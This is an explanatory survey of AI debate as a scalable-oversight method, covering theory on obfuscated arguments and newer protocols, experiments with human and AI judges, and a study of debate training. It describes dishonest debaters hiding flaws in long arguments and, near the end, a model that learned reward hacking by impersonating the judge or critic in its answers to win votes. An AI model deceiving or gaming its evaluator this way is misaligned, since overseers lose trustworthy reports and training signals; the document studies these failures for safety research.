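By the time the checks tell the judge much, she has read most of the argument, and debate was supposed to spare her that.

Splitting the steps further makes the fault harder to find. If each of the 100 steps is split into ten and only one of the 1,000 smaller steps is faulty, a critic who picks a step at random and then one of its parts finds the fault with probability 1/100 × 1/10, or 0.1%. Bob gained from every split in the prime-counting game because he knew which half was wrong. If he had to guess, he could pick the wrong half at each split.

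The judge can't take a critic's word that an argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument. She also can't side with the debater who has the better proof of their own answer without judging both proofs as a whole.

Barnes and Christiano give an example of such an argument using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The honest debater can prove that it has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none. At least one of those two claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to factor the number. Here the honest debater might be able to explain to the judge why the flaw is so hard to find. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned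 about arguments in which nothing looks suspicious.

They also give a recipe for arguments whose flaw nobody can find. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues for "A" and for "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then defends "A" with a new statement B, by arguing for "B implies A" and for "(B implies A) implies A". Both are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. The same method works for "A implies F". Two rounds give four statements, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. Seven rounds give 128, each more than 99% likely to be true, and the debater doesn't need to know which one is false.

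As far as they could tell, Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes acknowledged in a comment that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the evidence shows that the tactic exists but doesn't establish how often it would work.

The honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. An expert may have a much shorter reason for believing the answer, such as having solved many similar problems and sensing that the liar's approach will get messy. The judge doesn't share that experience, and the expert can't easily turn it into an argument.

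Amplification has an equivalent problem, which Barnes described in another comment. A question can be split into subquestions that the model can't answer correctly. People can't always tell whether an answer came from a split like that or from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted with arguments short enough for someone to search completely, and with arguments that stay correct unless many steps are faulty. Later theoretical work has explored both kinds.

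### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the first. In their protocols, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step, given enough time. In the 100-step example, Alice writes down every step, Bob reads them all and points to the faulty one, and a person judges that step. Bob can find the faulty step without guessing because he can compare each step with what he expects a person to say about it. If the argument had a million steps, Bob would have more work to do, but the person would still judge only one step.

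The theorems show that the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation being checked, and that the honest debater's work grows only polynomially, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these two limits. Another version covers human judgments that vary at random, so that the same question may get a different answer on another day.

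Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract or law can cost millions, so every passage matters. But paying experts to read each draft in full would make training far too expensive. With their protocol, experts would have to read only a few disputed sentences per contract, whatever its length.

*Debate is efficient with your time* instead measures the judge's work by how many bits she reads. Suppose the question depends on the output of a logic circuit with about a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, one for the value Alice gave it and two for its inputs, 23 in total. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. That is very little to read, but the count leaves out how hard it is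 to judge what she reads. The analysis also assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows where the error is.

Doubly-efficient debate is difficult because Alice may have to write too much. An AI system may reach its answer by a short route that only an AI can check, while the version a person could check is too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that researchers therefore want debaters to explore a small part of the long version without writing it all out. This requires splitting again, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

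### Bets on the parts

The second route is to accept only arguments that still hold if they contain a few faults. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely each answer is. The more likely he considers her answer, the more she earns.
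2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim is too high, too low or about right. Then she splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another. These estimates imply a new figure for the claim itself.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
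5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom, a person judges a single small claim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. If Bob calls a true claim unlikely, then as the debate moves to smaller claims, he must eventually contradict either himself or the person who judges the final claim. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches him late still makes up for her earlier losses.

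With an obfuscated argument, Bob no longer has to find the fault. For the argument with 100 steps, he can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is faulty and that each step is 99% likely to be sound. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. Suppose she picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and a person judges the step straight away. She gains 0.01 if it's sound and loses 0.99 if it's the faulty one. On average that gives her

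0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She could profit only if she knew something about where the flaw was, and she doesn't. Similarly, a code reviewer can often tell from a program's structure that it probably contains a bug without being able to find it. The programmer then has to provide enough tests to make the program as a whole credible.

According to the theorem, Bob can compete successfully against a dishonest Alice, averaged over many questions, with computational effort comparable to hers. Comparable effort is guaranteed only if each claim is split into a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q) for a split into q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The 100 steps would therefore have to form a tree with only a few branches at each point.

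### Stable arguments

Bob could give the same figures against an honest argument of 100 steps. Alice would know that every step was sound, but picking one would gain her only 0.01, too little to distinguish her from a liar. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts never add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A number ρ measures how much the doubts can add up. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

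Many arguments from evidence are more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of the studies on it are correct and support it, and two thirds of them meet both conditions. If a sixth of all the studies turned out to be badly flawed, there would still be no majority against the drug. In this example ρ is about 4, regardless of the number of studies.

An honest Alice can lose even though she is right unless she has a stable way to split the claim and knows the right answer to every subclaim. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. This limitation is reasonable in fields where human judgment is imprecise, because one should distrust a conclusion that fails if a single uncertain judgment is wrong. But it excludes long proofs and other arguments that depend on every step.

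The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability by how likely each subclaim is *given the others*. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. They also worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

Li and colleagues call this protocol simpler to carry out and analyse. After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one. He calculates the probabilities for this choice from the form of her argument and doesn't estimate anything.

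The table shows why random picks can work here even though they failed against obfuscated arguments. It covers the case where Alice's conclusion is false and she has hidden as few false subclaims as possible.

| Alice's argument | False subclaims she needs | Chance that Bob picks one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 2% |
| All 100 steps of a chain hold | 1 | 1% |

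To lie about a clear majority, Alice has to lie about many studies, and Bob will soon find one of those lies. The other two arguments are so sensitive that the rules can forbid them.

If the claim about each study rests on a similar body of evidence, and so on for three levels, Bob has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie all the way down. Repeating the search 300 times finds such a lie more than 99% of the time, while checking everything would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Splitting the chain of 100 steps into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes seven splits, and these multiply to 2⁷, or 128.

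The new protocol also makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. This is a stronger guarantee than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and is only sure to do well on average. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but not how they reach them. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgment this way. To handle less stable arguments, researchers will have to assume something about how people judge, such as how their verdicts on related questions fit together.

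### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

In most of this theory, the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask what happens if the debaters have to learn this. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The first debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the true answer. Success is measured by how few wrong answers the first debater proposes.

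Training each debater to lose as rarely as possible in the worst case can fail badly. For the second debater, the worst case is an opponent who is always right and argues perfectly. Against such an opponent it loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard giving up is as good as any other strategy. In one small example, the first debater has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument. If the second debater doesn't contest the answer, the judge accepts it and both debaters stay with it forever. On average they are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds. If training instead penalises the second debater only for losses it could have avoided, it always contests the answer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

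In another example, opponents can still be wrong in half of all rounds even with this better objective, because which argument would hold up changes unpredictably from question to question. Debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake in the same example. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, which equals the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed if they don't randomise. They suggest that developers consider training debaters to cooperate. But the result assumes that the debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, and nobody can reward them for that directly, because nobody in the process sees the true answers. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum in 2018 partly because two debaters with a shared reward might agree on the same lie.

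Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In a simpler example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, but at least 150 if about 100 verdicts are wrong. These problems are built as worst cases, and no measurement shows that real training behaves this way. Still, learning from debate lacks a guarantee that holds in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every guess and the rate of mistakes eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels.

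## People judging debates between AI systems

The harm from wrong verdicts depends on how often real judges give them. Researchers can measure that rate by asking people a question with a known answer, showing them a debate about it, and counting how many pick the right side.

A debate can raise that count by teaching the judge a fact or by correcting her reasoning. Suppose a judge believes that no passenger aircraft has ever flown faster than sound. If a debater mentions Concorde and she changes her mind, she has learned a fact. If she gets the Linda problem wrong, a debater can correct her reasoning by pointing out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, which she already knew. Debate needs to do both, because if judges make the same mistake in reasoning however many facts they hear, debaters can learn to exploit it. Most experiments so far are much better at detecting whether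 judges learned new facts than whether they reasoned better.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full story did no better with these arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

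Longer debates gave a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hid the whole story from the judge and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked real quotations, so a dishonest debater could omit passages but not fake them. The judge could question both sides and decided when to end the debate.

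Michael and colleagues compared debate with a baseline they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a system has learned to sound truthful to raters who can't tell true answers from false ones. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

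The judge's score was the logarithm (base 2) of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects to score −0.47, and one who is 99% sure expects −0.08. That difference equals the penalty for nearly eight extra rounds. Judges still stopped too soon in a third of the debates they got wrong, either after one round or just after changing their minds. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With consultancy, the most common problem was that the consultant obscured the evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better.

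These debates show that an opponent can bring out facts that a lone expert would hide. They can't show much about whether debate corrects a judge's mistaken beliefs, because the judges rarely favored either answer at the start. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

When GPT-4 played the experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid a story from the judge, but made their AI debaters more persuasive. For example, they generated several arguments and kept the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.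 Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

### Judges who start out with a false belief

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs about the topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten topics such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Judges first said what they believed about the topic in general, for instance whether anybody had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Then they chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The researchers wrote each false statement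 to fit the false general belief.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Neither had a text that the judge couldn't see, and no software checked their quotations. The liar had to argue consistently from the false general belief. For example, one debater would describe Concorde's commercial service while the other insisted that nobody had ever made supersonic passenger flight work, and the judge had to decide whose facts to believe.

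Across five experiments 507 people took part, each judging a single debate or consultancy. The table covers the two simplest conditions.

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
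| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If debate favoured neither answer, a switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, and adjusting for that raises the figure to 2.8%, which is still significant by the usual 5% standard.

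Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, 34 out of 80, but 18 of those judges went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Average confidence also rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

It's less clear that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was nine points ahead, but groups of this size would end up at least that far apart roughly a quarter of the time even if both methods worked equally well.

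Two other groups in the study also read debates and gave a verdict before discussing the question. Both started at about 50% accuracy. One gained 11 points and the other 4, and neither gain is statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The combined result is stronger evidence of a real benefit, but it suggests a gain of about 10 points instead of 16.

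Judges with a false general belief improved the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and neither belief group's change is significant by itself. More than half of the judges with a false general belief still chose the false statement after the debate.

### Does the correction carry over?

Another group of 89 judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the new one afterwards.

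Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since 58.4% is close to what judges scored when asked about the debated statement itself. But 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing. The difference between the two scores is also very uncertain, ranging from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data fit full transfer and almost no transfer about equally well.

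Even a clear result here would have shown only that people learned facts from the debate. Someone who learns from one debate that Concorde carried paying passengers can work out the answer about the crash. A test of whether debate improves reasoning would need a new question on another topic, where the debate doesn't reveal the answer but people are tempted to make the same kind of mistake.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA's materials, and no expert in the fields checked them. The questions are hard because people don't know the subject, and none needs a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also chose which statements the debaters argued for. A system trained to win could look for the false claims that people most readily believe, and the experiment doesn't measure how well judges would assess those.

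### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining judges' votes improves accuracy. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used the votes already collected to work out what each group would have decided. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

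Most of this improvement comes from the debate. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, so voting adds about five points. Weighting votes by confidence makes sense because confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61% chose the right answer, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75.

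Voting helped much less in groups where most members started with a false general belief. After the debate, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time in these groups, compared with 86% in groups where most members started with a true one.

Group discussion didn't make people more accurate. In one condition, two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

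### Firm opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject many people feel strongly about, COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, and had them assess claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. People with broadly correct views can still misjudge such claims. For example, somebody who believes in masks might reject the true statement that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

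Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and judges could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, and a statistically insignificant 5 points higher for sceptics. But both groups gained about 7 points from debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained 5.

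Consultants did the most damage when they argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one. About half of those judges gave up the right answer, including 60% of the mainstream judges among them. Judges were less likely to give up a correct answer after a debate. Of those who began at least 70% sure of one, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

But debate was no better than consultancy at correcting firmly held mistakes. Among judges who began at least 70% sure of a *wrong* answer, 33% switched after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So debate's advantage for judges with strong opinions came mainly from helping them keep true beliefs. Since Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters and consultants relevant scientific sources to cite, the experiment can't show whether the judges who changed their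 minds had learned new facts or had weighed familiar ones better.

### When the model is usually right

A consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline, since a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. Ordinary AI systems usually try to give the right answer. If a system is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, and an oversight method has to beat that score to be useful. Researchers call this tougher baseline *open consultancy* because the model chooses which answer to defend.

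In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple methods for countering confirmation bias. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from a language model. Half the participants first read one argument for each answer, a debate with a single turn, and then everyone could question the model freely. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly.

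The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) reports one encouraging result that averages hide. People who had read both arguments did better when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the person had caught it in a contradiction, pieced together an answer from several questions, or both. This is evidence that judges reasoned well, but a model that lied consistently would give them much less evidence to use.

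The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of questions written by GPT-4 to help them check. The list didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

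After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they had come to trust the AI's answer more because they had found nothing against it. Access to more facts wasn't enough to correct them. But experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so some participants may never have found the facts they needed.

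An earlier success may also owe less to good judgment than it seemed. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the factual questions and found that longer conversations tended to end in worse answers. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the model gets 75 right, including 20 of those 30. Together they get 30 + 55 = 85, without the person checking any of the model's answers. If another model gets all 30 of those right but still 75 overall, the pair also gets 75, no better than the model alone.

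Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, and they say little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general. They knew of no published experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues' results don't change that, since their consultants also had to defend assigned answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than their debaters, got about 85% of their questions right before reading any debate, so anyone who trusted its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates. But trusting a model only works if it is honest, and debate is meant for cases where people can't assume that.

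Whether the judge hears both sides also matters. In an ordinary consultancy, the judge hears neither the case for the other answer nor any rebuttal. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the reason may just be that they heard both cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. When each side gets only one turn, this looks the same to the judge as a debate.

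### Telling facts and reasoning apart

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in what the judges lacked and what the researchers compared debate with.

| Experiment | What judges lacked | Compared with | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | A consultant with an assigned answer | An opponent brings out useful facts |
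| Recchia and colleagues (one-turn debate) | Specialist knowledge | A model that chooses its answer | Judges know better when to distrust the model |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific evidence, and often an open mind | A consultant with an assigned answer | Judges change or keep beliefs for the better, for either reason |
| Carro and colleagues | Technical knowledge; half had a false belief | Their own earlier answer, and a consultant | Judges correct false beliefs, for either reason |

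None of these designs isolates the effect of debate on judges' reasoning. To do that, a study would need questions that judges tend to get wrong even when they have all the relevant facts before the debate, such as the Linda problem.

It would also help to ask judges for their reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the actual mistake. A judge who rejects a bad argument for a bad reason may get the next question wrong. The paper's datasets therefore include long solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. They also include arguments that give the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Researchers could use these to test whether debate leads judges to the real flaw.

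### AI models as judges

Since people can't judge every debate in training, Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges on the same claims. The table shows accuracy for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
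| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are significant. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had few facts to offer them. In the story experiments, AI judges couldn't know the answer beforehand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a way to produce training rewards. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

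The small models had a cruder problem, which was that they tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. Carro and colleagues exposed this bias by showing every debate in both orders.

To imitate people with false beliefs, they also told models what to believe about each topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief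 may just have been following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues had more success when they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After a debate, GPT-4o judged correctly up to 78.5% of the time with these personas, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues' AI juries did little better than single judges. Expanding a panel from three members to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, copies in the minority changed their answer three times as often as copies in the majority. Minorities changed their answer somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong, though this difference could be due to chance.

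Discussion did raise the accuracy of mixed panels, which had seven judges drawn from five models, from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so they can't say whether the variety of models or the variety of personas made the difference.

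## Training models by debate before a weaker AI judge (2026)

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts had no effect on the debaters, but in training they shape how the debaters argue next. A judge may rarely see the kind of bad argument that fools it at first, but a debater that wins with such an argument will use it more often. A judge's accuracy before training therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy at the end.

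An early attempt at such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a reading task based on stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The fully trained debater won 67% of rounds against other versions of itself, and the initial version won 31%. The debater also learned to quote the story more, while a consultant trained without an opponent learned to quote it less. Because the answers were assigned and half of them were wrong, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

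Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The last author, Rohin Shah, had argued in 2019 that debate may inherit the meaning of feedback from people. In this experiment, however, a weaker AI model judges the debates instead of a person.

### Eight votes on each solution

Alice receives a competition mathematics problem and writes a solution. Bob writes a critique of it. The judge then reads the problem and both texts, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions, and it can think privately before writing in either role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays the same throughout training.

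The judge votes eight times on each debate, and Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins. If she wins six, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

The judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that accuracy and soon surpasses it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that uses its previous model to supervise the next one.

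They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the first, there is no Bob, and the judge votes on the solution alone. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace people's ratings. In the second, a program checks Alice's answer against the correct one, which shows roughly how well she could do with perfect verdicts. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure progress.

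The game is simpler than the one proposed in 2018, in which both debaters chose the answers they defended. Here Bob has to argue against Alice's answer even when it's right, because he gains only if the judge rejects it. He gets one critique, with no further rounds to narrow the dispute. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer.

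### Peak accuracy

| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

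(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Both differences are small, so small errors in the measured peaks would change this percentage a lot. The same formula would give 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if the peak with known answers were at the lower end of its own. There were three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

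The more useful result is that with debate, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, it fell while her reward kept rising. Developers need this stability when they don't know the answers, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may train well past that point. If they knew the answers, they could stop training at the peak.

Debate took longer to reach that point. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable. They also played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training steps, and there was no clear sign of the cycles of lying and honesty that Irving and his co-authors had worried about.

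### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

Judge hacking means learning to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues track how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

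Suppose that Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.15 | 43% | 0.21 |

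In the second row, the judge's accuracy still looks tolerable because most answers are right and the judge accepts nearly everything. But its MCC falls, because it can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones any more. The MCC also falls in the third row, where the judge rejects too many answers.

The MCC can fall without anyone fooling the judge, because as Alice improves, her remaining mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch. In the runs without Bob, however, Alice's accuracy fell along with the MCC, and her solutions leave little doubt that she was fooling the judge.

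### What Alice and Bob learned

Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. After 30% of training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such impersonations, and after 60%, almost all did. Alice also wrote very authoritatively, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

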